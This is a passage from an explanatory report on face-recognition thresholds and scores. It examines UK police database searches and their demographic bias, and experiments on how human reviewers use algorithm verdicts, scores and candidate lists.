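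The size of the advantage depends on the action. In 1,000 comparisons where 100 of the candidates are the right person, again with D's bell curves, a threshold of 0.40 reports a match for 99 of those 100 and for 17 of the 900 strangers. The table totals the mistakes, weighted by severity. A needless check counts as 1 and a missed check as 19, while a wrongful arrest counts as 9 and a missed arrest as 1.

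| What the user does | Total cost for records checks | Total cost for arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on every match at a threshold of 0.40 | 40 | 152 |
| Acts on every match at a threshold of 0.53 | 237 | 18 |
| Sees scores and applies the best cut-off for the action | 39 | 18 |
| Never acts | 1,900 | 100 |

A threshold of 0.40 is nearly ideal for records checks but too low for arrests. A match at that threshold means only an 85% chance of the right person, and an arrest requires 90%, so an officer who sees only the verdict would do better to arrest nobody. Showing scores lets the same system serve both purposes.

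Blackwell's ideal user knows the likelihood ratio for each score, the starting odds and how serious each kind of error is, combines them correctly, and can ignore useless information without effort. The studies of likelihood ratios showed that few people come close to this. Only experiments with real reviewers can show whether scores help them.

The argument also depends on the user bearing the main harm from errors. A missed match affects a detective with an unsolved case, but a wrongful arrest mostly harms the person arrested. With scores, a detective can pursue leads that the public would consider too weak, and better information makes this easier. That is a reason for someone else to set the threshold, if that person would weigh the two harms more fairly than the detective.

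### Referring the doubtful cases

A system can also return one of three answers: match, no match, or no decision. Engineers call the third the *reject option*. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for using it in the 1950s and 1970s, for machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's rule, the machine names the most probable character only if its probability is high enough. Otherwise it rejects the image and a person reads it.

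When the two errors have different costs, the rule has two cut-offs. If C_r is the cost of referring a case for further work, referral is the best choice when:

C_r / C_fn < *p* < 1 − C_r / C_fp

If the arrest losses stay at 9 and 1 and further inquiries carry a loss of 0.3, the detective should drop candidates whose probability of being the culprit is below 30%, arrest those above 97% and investigate the rest. With a starting chance of 1 in 10, these limits correspond to scores of 0.45 and 0.56, so D, at 0.46, falls just inside the range for investigation. If further inquiries carried a loss above 0.9, the detective should never investigate, because deciding at once would always give a smaller expected loss.

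The rule depends on an accurate estimate of C_r. If the reviewer who receives the doubtful cases also makes mistakes, C_r must include the expected cost of those mistakes, which are most likely on doubtful cases.

A police face search with a threshold uses only the lower of the two cut-offs. The software returns either nobody or some people for an officer to review, and no score is high enough to trigger an arrest automatically. If review by a trained officer took little effort and did no harm, C_r would be small and the threshold should be low. If the people reviewed run a real risk of becoming suspects, the threshold should be higher. British police chiefs faced this choice in 2024, when they raised the threshold for national face searches and then lowered it again.

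### The Police National Database

The Police National Database (PND) lets UK forces search about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, reports around 25,000 face searches a month in its *Summary* (2025). The database uses an algorithm that Cognitec released in 2020 and has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

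The Home Office provides the system but does not choose its threshold. According to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026), a chief constable sets it for every force on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces nationally. The Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds.

It did, however, commission a test of the algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how the laboratory placed photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting and extras agencies but also some police cadets, among about 180,000 custody images, which were divided evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The test included 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in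 all but three of the 3,513 searches.

The table shows the results at different thresholds. The last column gives the number of searches that stop returning strangers for each search that stops returning the right person, as the threshold rises from the row above. This figure is based on the assumption that the right person is in the gallery in half of all searches.

| Threshold | Right person returned, when present | Somebody returned, when the right person is absent | Wrong results avoided per right person lost |
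|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | – |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | about 65 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | about 21 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.04 |

The last column shows how bad one error must be relative to the other to justify each setting. Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 makes sense only if missing the right person is at least 65 times as bad as returning strangers, and raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 only if returning strangers is more than 25 times as bad as a miss. Someone who thought the two errors about equally bad would choose a setting between 0.80 and 0.85.

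### Unequal errors

The errors were unevenly distributed. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.80, where the laboratory analysed wrong results, and at 0.90, where there were no wrong results but misses became common.

| Person in the probe | Somebody returned when the right person is absent, at 0.80 | Right person missed, at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 8.7% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.1% |
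| Black | 5.5% | 13.1% |
| White women | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 17.0% |

The often-repeated claim that the system produces false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women comes from the 0.80 column. The gap is real, but its size is uncertain because the 0.1% rate for white women represents roughly one search. At 0.85, the differences in wrong results were not statistically significant.

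A wrong result can harm people in the gallery who resemble the unknown person in the probe, though it does no direct harm to that person. Most of these lookalikes belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 produces about six more lists of strangers for each extra right person found when the probe shows a Black woman, but fewer than one for every ten when it shows a white woman. If everybody has the same threshold, the number of lists of strangers for each extra right person therefore differs widely between groups.

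Raising the threshold removes that disparity but creates another. At 0.90, the algorithm missed Black people most often and Asian people least often. A missed suspect may benefit from the error, but the victim of the crime does not.

Measures of bias can also conflict. With no threshold and an even mix of probes, Black women were the top wrong candidate in 20% of searches for absent people and white men in 13%. A threshold of 0.70 widened the gap, with Black women making up 37% of the top wrong candidates and white men 4%. But only about a third of the searches still returned anybody, so the number of Black women wrongly listed first fell from 20 per 100 searches to about 13. A force that looked only at the shares would conclude that it should abolish the threshold, which would put more innocent people of every group on lists.

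The National Physical Laboratory also estimated that if the probes matched the ethnicity and sex of people arrested, 29% of the top wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70 would be white men and 9% would be Black women. This is because police arrest far more white men than Black women.

### How police chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again

Another minister, Hanson (2025), said in a written answer, *Biometrics*, that the laboratory shared its initial findings with the Home Office between March and October 2024 and that ministers learned of the bias that October. The public learned of it on 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published the test. Days later, the journalists Wilding and Boffey used NPCC documents to report, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, that police chiefs had known since September 2024. The NPCC had ordered a higher threshold,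 then reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, later confirmed the reversal. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarises the inspectorate's account, in which the NPCC told chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month. The two accounts agree if the NPCC gave its order in October. In both accounts, the stricter setting lasted only weeks.

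According to the NPCC documents, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced potential matches from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from about 14,000 to 3,500. The documents record that the change greatly reduced the bias, but also that forces complained the searches now "returned results of limited benefit".

Neither percentage shows how many of the lost potential matches included the right person, which the NPCC most needed to know. Of every 100 searches, 42 stopped producing a potential match. If 5 of those 42 had included the right person and 37 had included only strangers, the lower threshold would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than seven times as bad as a list of strangers. If 20 had included the right person, a miss would need to be only slightly worse than a list of strangers.

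The laboratory's results can't establish whether most of the vanished matches were strangers. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 in its test lost only 8% of the right people, but the volunteers' photographs were sharp and taken at close range. With blurred stills, a strict threshold could remove many more of the right people. The real gallery is also about 100 times as large as the test gallery, so it holds more look-alikes.

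Police forces could have answered the question by following up a sample of searches at both settings. Two years later, inspectors found that forces generally couldn't show that face searches had improved their performance.

### The arguments for each setting

One of the two arguments for the lower threshold is that it finds people. The Home Office reports that, at the setting police use, the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower did that well. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but judging by the 99% figure, it is one at which the test found large differences between groups.

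The police also argue that wrong candidates do little harm, because a trained operator and then an investigating officer must compare every candidate with the probe. They must also treat any match as intelligence and look for other evidence before acting. In terms of the reject option, this is an argument that C_r is small. The laboratory did not test human review, so its figures are not evidence for or against the claim.

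Pete Fussey, a professor who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that wrong matches waste police time as well as harming the people identified. This second point challenges the forces' own argument, because the lower setting makes extra work for detectives if most of the additional candidates are not the person police are looking for.

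Others objected to the secrecy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police but learned of the bias only about a week before publication, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) wrote *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* on behalf of the police and crime commissioners, who oversee local forces. They accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but said this was "more by luck than design".

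According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND face searches by November 2025. This is weak evidence of safety, because a force may never connect a wrongful arrest with a biased search, and nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a wrong match. The inspectorate investigated in 2026 and could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

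On the evidence available, the critics have the stronger case about how the NPCC made its decision. It knew how many potential matches the higher threshold had removed, but it has not shown how many of those were correct. The lower setting may still have been right, particularly for serious crimes, where a miss does far more harm than the loss of an hour of an officer's time. The formula implies a lower threshold for murder inquiries than for shoplifting, which a single national threshold doesn't allow.

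### The position in late 2026

*Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, which the inspectorate HMICFRS published in November 2026, says that police have taken steps to address the bias but need to do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests. It also reports that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a potential match, which weakens the claim that wrong candidates are harmless. The campaign group Big Brother Watch responded that police should not keep using the algorithm "at biased settings" with so few safeguards.

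The Home Office has responded with a new algorithm from IDEMIA. A better algorithm can reduce both kinds of error at once, which a new threshold cannot. The National Physical Laboratory found that the IDEMIA algorithm can run at settings with no statistically significant difference between groups. The Home Office had planned operational tests for early 2026. It now intends to make the algorithm available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

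The government also plans to change who supervises these decisions. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a statute and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Police would have to show evidence from independent tests that their systems do not discriminate by age, sex or race. This evidence would apply only at the thresholds tested, so the body would also need to know which threshold the police were using.

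## How reviewers respond to a verdict and to a score

In theory, a user who sees a score can do at least as well as one who sees only "match" or "no match", provided the user knows how likely a match is at each score. Psychologists have tested real people by showing them two photographs of strangers together with an algorithm's output, then asking whether the photographs show the same person. Participants judge one pair at a time, as an officer does at a passport desk.

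People find it difficult to match faces without help. Error rates of 10% to 20% are common even with good photographs, and rates above 30% are common with more varied ones, according to Carragher and Hancock (2022) in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. In one study they cite, passport officers were no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers judged from 57% to 95% of pairs correctly.

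### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who says that two different people are the same person may be bad at telling faces apart, or may say "match" too readily. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each pair of faces gives the reviewer an impression of resemblance. Pairs of the same person usually give a stronger impression than pairs of different people, but the two ranges overlap, as an algorithm's scores do.

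*Sensitivity* (d′, "dee-prime") is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions for the two kinds of pair. The *criterion* (c) is how strong an impression the reviewer needs before saying "match". It works like the software's threshold, except that reviewers may not know where theirs is.

Researchers calculate both from the reviewer's answers. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer calls a match, and F the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer calls a match. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then:

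d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A criterion of 0 favours neither answer. A negative criterion means the reviewer leans towards "match", and a positive one towards "no match". The table shows three invented reviewers who each judge 100 pairs from the same person and 100 pairs from different people.

| Reviewer | Same-person pairs called a match | Different-person pairs called a match | d′ | c | Correct answers |
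|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 | 168 of 200 |
| Ben | 93 | 31 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 162 of 200 |
| Chloe | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 | 138 of 200 |

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling faces apart, but Ben needs less resemblance before he says "match". Chloe makes as many false matches as Ben, but she does so because she is worse at telling faces apart. Asking Ben to be stricter could bring his results in line with Ana's, but the same request would only lead Chloe to make fewer false matches and miss more true ones.

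The best criterion depends on the base rate and on how much harm each error does. If 90% of pairs show the same person, Ben is right 91% of the time and Ana 84%. A reviewer with their sensitivity would then get the most answers right with a criterion of about −1.1, but would let through more than half of all impostors. If accepting an impostor is nine times as bad as stopping a genuine traveller, the best criterion is 0 again.

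### What a label changes

In an experiment by the psychologists Fysh and Bindemann, people matched faces more accurately when the pair came with a correct label and less accurately when the label was wrong. Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces, which should reduce sensitivity.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how people respond to a verdict. They asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, and analysed the answers of the 343 who correctly judged two additional, easy pairs of celebrities. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, and were told that the label came from a computer or from another person. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest,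 so the labels contained no information about the right answer.

| Label | Same-person pairs called a match | Different-person pairs called a match | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels shifted reviewers' criterion for calling a pair a match. When the label read "same person" rather than "different people", reviewers made 8 more false matches per 100 pairs of strangers and 6 more correct matches per 100 pairs showing the same person. Near the middle of the seven-point answer scale, the difference was about one step, enough to turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person".

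Sensitivity (d′) did not change measurably, which counts against the idea that labels distract people from the faces. A small loss is still possible, because the estimates were uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction. Hua and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people moved further towards the algorithm's answer when the faces were masked, so labels may have more influence when faces are harder to compare.

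An ideal reviewer would have ignored Howard and colleagues' labels, which were right only half the time. Real algorithms are right far more often, and their mistakes usually involve look-alikes or poor photographs. A reviewer who never adjusted their judgement towards such an algorithm's verdict would also be making a mistake.

### Why people with an aid do worse than the aid

Carragher and Hancock built a more realistic aid from an algorithm's actual scores. The algorithm sorted all 168 pairs in their test correctly, so the researchers added errors by reversing its verdict on the pairs that scored closest to the threshold. In their first experiment, participants judged 84 pairs alone and 84 with the aid, which was right on 82 of those 84. The researchers told them exactly how accurate the aid would be.

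Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, ran a similar test with 160 people and a different set of faces. Hua and colleagues tested 129 people, who saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds.

| Experiment and output | People alone | People with the aid | The aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, verdict | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
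| Carragher and Hancock, verdict and score | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and colleagues, verdict | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Hua and colleagues, verdict | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

The aid helped in every experiment, but the average participant would have been more accurate by always copying its verdict. In the first row, people were wrong on 16.5% of pairs and the aid was wrong on 2.4%, so people contradicted a correct verdict in at least 14% of their answers.

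People also accepted wrong verdicts. When the aid wrongly called two different people a match, accuracy on those pairs was about 15 percentage points lower than without the aid. Giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves is called *automation bias*, and rejecting correct output from a reliable machine is called *disuse*. The groups in these experiments did both, so simply telling people to rely on the aid more, or less, would reduce one error and increase the other.

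In Hua and colleagues' experiment, participants gave a first answer, then saw the aid's verdict and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The table shows how often they switched to the aid's answer at each level of confidence, as a share of all answers at that level, including those that already agreed with the aid.

| Confidence in first answer | Switched when the aid was right | Switched when the aid was wrong |
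|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 16% | 15% |
| Definitely | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Relying on the aid when unsure is sensible, because participants' guesses were right only 57% of the time. But participants knew only how unsure they were themselves, not how close a pair's score was to the threshold of 0.4. The verdict was the same whether the pair scored just above the threshold or far above it. The aid's six wrong verdicts were all on pairs that scored near the threshold, between 0.28 and 0.47. Seeing the scores would have given participants a reason to doubt those verdicts.

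Time pressure made people rely on the aid more. They changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs they had seen for 2 seconds and 14.8% of those they had seen for 10. The aid also improved accuracy most at 2 seconds, so final accuracy varied little, from 77.6% at 2 seconds to 79.8% at 10. Hua and colleagues expected people in a hurry to accept more wrong verdicts, but found no significant increase. The experiment included only two wrong verdicts at each speed, so it could easily have missed an increase.

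People can judge roughly how good an aid is overall. In another of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, an aid that was right on 93% of pairs improved accuracy, and one that was right on only 55% left it about the same. The results were similar when participants had heard only that the aid would be right on "most" pairs. But participants could not reliably pick out the individual verdicts that were wrong. Even when the aid erred only on pairs that over 89% of people judge correctly on their own, participants often failed to correct it.

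### Adding a score to the verdict

In the experiment in the second row of the earlier table, Carragher and Hancock showed people the score beside the verdict, as in "0.75 (same)", and explained that the threshold was 0.50. Accuracy rose by 10.4 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for people who saw only the verdict, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had predicted a smaller improvement with scores, because people might overrule an aid that was nearly always right when its score was near the threshold.

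The scores could have helped a great deal. The two wrong verdicts had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than any correct verdict. Someone who copied the aid on the other 82 pairs and judged those two without it, with ordinary accuracy, would have averaged over 99%. But participants didn't know where the errors were, and with only two errors they had little chance to find out.

Signal detection theory gives another measure of the lost opportunity. If a person and an aid make independent errors, and the person weighs both sources of evidence perfectly, their combined sensitivity is:

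d′ (together) = √(d′ (person)² + d′ (aid)²)

People in this group had a d′ of 1.63 alone and the aid had 3.96, so together they could in theory have reached about 4.3. They reached 2.52. The true maximum was probably lower than 4.3, because people and algorithms tend to find some of the same pairs difficult, but it was at least 3.96, which people could have reached by copying the aid's answers.

Carragher and Hancock's results are weak evidence that scores make no difference, because they compared two experiments that they had run separately and let participants answer only "same" or "different". Those answers would not show whether a low score had made a participant less confident in answering "same".

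### A score against a verdict

Mueller and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two formats, recruiting 54 Londoners who saw only the score and 56 who saw only the verdict. Both groups judged the same 160 pairs of men's faces, which reflected London's ethnic mix. Sixteen of the pairs (10%) showed different people. The algorithm sorted every pair correctly, and the researchers added no errors. They told participants that about 10% of pairs would be mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs.

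Participants rated each pair twice on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", first without the algorithm's output and then with it. Mueller and colleagues rescaled the algorithm's scores to run from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5, to make them easier to read, and explained this to the group that saw them.

Sensitivity was almost identical in the two groups, and the algorithm's output improved it by a similar amount in both. Nobody reached 100%, although anyone could have done so by following the algorithm on every pair.

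The criterion did differ between the groups (p = .003). People who saw verdicts leaned further towards "match" and therefore accepted more impostors. Mueller and colleagues think that people who saw "match" on nine pairs out of ten came to expect it. People who saw scores saw that some of those matches had only just passed the threshold, which may have kept them more cautious.

The gap between the groups was already present in the first ratings, which people gave before they saw the output for that pair. Verdicts therefore seem to have changed how people judged later faces by themselves, as well as swaying the answers they accompanied. The criterion for these first ratings fell early in the session and then stayed low in the verdict group, but fell more slowly in the score group.

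Another possible explanation is that the people in the verdict group were more inclined to say "match" from the start. Mueller and colleagues recruited the two groups one after the other and did not assign people at random. The rapid early fall suggests that experience in the task played a part, but only an experiment with random assignment could settle the question.

A third group of 111 people judged the same faces without any algorithm. Their criterion did not differ significantly from the verdict group's, but they leaned towards "match" more than the score group did. This suggests that verdicts may not create a bias. Instead, people may drift towards "match" whenever most pairs match, and scores may slow the drift. The comparison is imperfect because the third group rated the similarity of every pair before deciding which ones matched.

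Whether the score group's stricter criterion is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With one impostor in ten, leaning somewhat towards "match" produces more correct answers overall, as Ben's results showed. But at a border, accepting an impostor may be much worse than delaying a genuine traveller. Mueller and colleagues give the example of Shamima Begum, who left Britain in 2015 on her older sister's passport. An agency that worries more about impostors than delays has a reason to prefer the score.

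### Confidence that follows the score

The format most clearly affected confidence. For each pair, Mueller and colleagues measured how far people moved along the six-point scale after seeing the output, as a share of the distance they could have moved. Someone who went from 4 ("guess same") to 5 ("think same") had moved half the distance to 6.

People who saw scores changed their confidence more when the score was further from the threshold. The correlation between the score and the change in confidence was .68 for matching pairs and .63 for mismatching pairs, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect linear one. Among people who saw only verdicts, the correlations were −.11 and .06, neither distinguishable from zero. A match that barely passed the threshold raised their confidence as much as a match with a score near 1.

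The correlation of .63 is imprecise because it is based on only 16 mismatching pairs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about .2 to .9. The result for the 144 matching pairs is much more precise. Together with the flat lines for the verdict group, it shows that people with no training in face matching can adjust their confidence to a score.

Mueller and colleagues describe the verdict group as relatively overconfident on pairs near the threshold and recommend that users always see the score. But the algorithm was right on every pair in this experiment, so extra doubt could not help anyone catch a mistake. The recommendation depends on the reasonable assumption that a real algorithm's errors lie mostly near the threshold, where the scores would make people more careful.

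### When the verdict or the score is wrong

In the doctoral thesis *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (University of Glasgow, 2024), Ng tested whether scores help people discount wrong verdicts. Thirty-six people judged pairs of faces labelled "same" or "different". In one block of trials they also saw a dissimilarity score, which is higher when two faces are less alike. Each block included 25 matching pairs that Ng had deliberately labelled "different". The table covers only matching pairs because there were too few mismatching pairs to analyse.

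| Label on a matching pair | Accuracy with label and score | Accuracy with label only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ("same") | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| Wrong ("different") | 55.2% | 57.0% |

The wrong labels reduced accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points, and the scores made no significant difference. But participants trusted the wrong labels less than the correct ones, with average ratings of about 46 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, again with little difference between the formats.

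Ng's design gave the scores little chance to help. The wrong labels went on the matching pairs with the highest dissimilarity scores, so the number beside a wrong "different" also indicated that the faces were unlike each other. The label and the score came from the same comparison, so a reviewer who treats them as separate evidence counts the same evidence twice. Although a score can show that an algorithm's verdict was a close call, it can't reveal a confident mistake, such as a high similarity score for twins.

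In a smaller pilot study, Ng showed 16 students dissimilarity scores without labels and compared them with 16 who saw only the faces. The algorithm was weak. Given one matching and one mismatching pair, it would rank them correctly only 74% of the time. Students who saw its scores had lower sensitivity than those who did not, but the statistical test appears to treat the 32 students as 64 independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. If the difference is real, the likely cause is that students sometimes relied on misleading scores when their own judgment was sound.

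### Trust in the aid

Many researchers believe people will use an aid well if their trust in it matches its reliability, and they hope that scores or explanations will produce that match. Carragher and colleagues tested how trust relates to accuracy. Before using the aid, participants rated their trust in it and their confidence in their own ability, each from 0 to 10. Relative trust is the trust rating minus the confidence rating.

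People with more relative trust tended to achieve a larger share of the improvement possible with the aid (a correlation of .32). When asked directly, 130 people said they trusted the aid and 30 said they did not. Median accuracy rose by 10 percentage points among those who trusted it and by 6.25 among those who did not. Even those who trusted the aid did worse as a group than the aid alone.

Most people seem to have intended to overrule the aid. They knew it would be right on 95% of pairs, so they could have scored 95% by copying it. Yet 127 of the 160 predicted that they would score lower with its help, and the average prediction was 81.5%. Their confidence in themselves was not significantly related to their accuracy when working alone, so it was a poor reason to disagree with the aid.

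More trust helped here because the aid was much better than the average participant. The same level of trust would do harm with an algorithm as weak as the one in Ng's pilot study. A measure of trust therefore can't show whether someone uses an aid well unless the aid's accuracy is known.

General attitudes to technology predicted very little. Mueller and colleagues gave the verdict group a ten-question survey about trust in AI, and people's answers were unrelated to their accuracy with or without the algorithm. Ng found that a general tendency to trust machines did not predict people's decisions, but their trust in the label on a particular pair did. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, 18% of people asked about human identifications said they distrusted them, compared with 8% of those asked about a computer's, but labels from either source moved people's answers by the same amount. An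 agency would learn more from testing its reviewers on verdicts it knows to be right or wrong than from asking them whether they trust the software.

### Graded alarms

Engineers studied a similar choice of format in control rooms and cockpits long before modern face recognition. An ordinary alarm has a single threshold and is either on or off. Designers often set the threshold low to avoid missing an emergency, but this produces many false alarms, which operators may begin to ignore. A graded alarm has at least two thresholds, so it might show an amber warning when a fault is possible and a red alarm when one is likely.

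Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested graded alarms with only four participants, who performed a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers for signs of a signal. An automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to the load on it. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that people with likelihood information might respond to fewer alarms overall but were more likely to respond to true alarms than to false ones. This advantage was clearest when the workload was high.

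Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared ordinary and graded alarms more directly. Sixty people ran a simulated chemical plant, where they had to order supplies and respond to an alarm system that checked containers for faults. Both systems produced the same number of alerts. The ordinary system showed all of them in red, while the graded system showed most in amber and used red only for the most likely faults. With the graded system, people made fewer wrong decisions about containers and completed more orders.

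Some participants could also inspect a container before deciding whether to repair it. Inspections improved decisions with both systems, but only people with the ordinary alarm completed fewer orders as a result. This is probably because people with the graded alarm could act on red alarms at once and inspect only after amber ones.

People also reported more trust in the graded system, but trust may not explain why they performed better. Wiczorek and Manzey note in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* that most theories hold that an alarm's reliability affects people's responses through their trust in it, but that recent research has failed to confirm this.

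These results are more favourable to graded output than the face-matching results, and differences between the tasks could explain why. The plant operators had a second job, so knowing which alerts to take seriously saved them time. They had also practised on 60 containers, with a sound marking each mistake, which let them learn how often an amber warning was false. Unless they inspected a container, the alarm was their only evidence about it. People who compare faces form their own impression, and they often prefer it to the algorithm's answer even when the algorithm is far more accurate.

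### When a score can improve decisions

A score is most useful to someone who can do something other than guess when in doubt. Suppose 10,000 travellers pass a desk and 1,000 of them are impostors, the same proportion as in Mueller and colleagues' experiment. With the bell curves assumed earlier for record D and a threshold of 0.40, the software would report about 8,909 matches, about 19 of them false.

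An officer who sees only verdicts cannot tell which matches to recheck. If the officer rechecks 7% of them at random, they will include about one of the 19 false matches on average. An officer who sees scores can recheck the matches that scored below 0.50, which also make up about 7% of all matches but include about 17 of the false ones. The officer still has to recognise the impostors on a second look or check in another way, such as by asking questions or examining a second document.

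In the face-matching experiments described here, participants looked at one pair at a time and had to answer without being able to request a second document or consult a colleague. Someone who saw a score near the threshold learned that the algorithm's verdict was less certain, but got no better evidence to use instead. That may be why scores changed people's confidence in Mueller and colleagues' experiment but not their sensitivity.

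People are likely to ignore or misuse a score if nobody has shown them how often verdicts with that score are wrong. Explaining the threshold produced no significant benefit in Carragher and Hancock's experiment. Practice with feedback might do more, as it may have for the plant operators, but it would have to use the agency's own algorithm and the kind of photographs its reviewers see. Otherwise, reviewers could learn to check less carefully at scores that are reliable for passport portraits but misleading for stills from a shop camera.

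## Why a list of look-alikes is hard to judge

In those face-matching experiments, people judged pairs of photographs that researchers had chosen, one pair at a time. In a police search, the software selects the faces most similar to the probe, so the strangers on a candidate list are the ones a reviewer is most likely to mistake for the right person.

### How a search selects look-alikes

Suppose again that strangers' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The table shows how high the closest strangers should score in galleries of different sizes. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, pairs of photographs of the same person scored 0.67 on average.

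| Strangers in the gallery | Score that one stranger should reach | Score that eight strangers should reach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

In a gallery of 100, the closest stranger barely passes a threshold of 0.40. If the gallery holds a million people, all eight candidates on a list could be strangers who resemble the probe as closely as a second photograph of the same person usually does. The exact scores depend on the bell curve being accurate far out in its tail, which 78 pairs of faces can't confirm. But adding people to a gallery can never lower the highest score among the strangers, and usually raises it.

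*Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* describes the same trade-off for fingerprints. A larger database is more likely to include the true source of a print, but also more likely to include a look-alike, which can make the examiner's task harder.

A more accurate algorithm is more likely to put the right person first, but when that person is not in the gallery, it still returns the people in it who look most like them.

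### Eight candidates from a million passports

When someone applies for a passport, the Australian Passport Office searches its stored photographs to check whether that person already has a passport under another name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people review the lists of look-alikes these searches produce.

The researchers used real application photographs as probes. Software from Cognitec searched more than a million passport photographs and picked the eight closest strangers for each applicant. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to find the applicant or say that the applicant was absent. The researchers shuffled the photographs so that participants could not tell which one the software had ranked first.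 Participants' mistakes therefore came from the resemblance between the faces, not from deference to a rank.

In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists. They were right on 45.1% of lists for adults in their forties, 41.1% for people aged 14 to 22 and 39.0% for children aged 6 to 13. The children's lists were the hardest even though the two photographs of each child were taken about six years apart, compared with nearly ten for the adults.

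The second experiment compared untrained people with two groups of passport staff. Reviewers check candidate lists as one of many tasks, while specialist examiners analyse faces in cases of suspected fraud. Everyone had 18 seconds per list.

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

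Rejecting every list would have scored 50%, slightly more than the students or the reviewers scored, but it would have caught no fraud. Participants got some information from the faces, since picking at random among the nine possible answers would have scored 11%. The time limit probably doesn't explain the poor results, because the students in the first experiment had no time limit on each list and did no better.

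The reviewers checked an average of 60 lists a day. Their time at the office ranged from two months to 26 years, but it was unrelated to accuracy in either staff group. Individual accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, had already found no link between experience and accuracy when officers compared single pairs. In one test, officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them.

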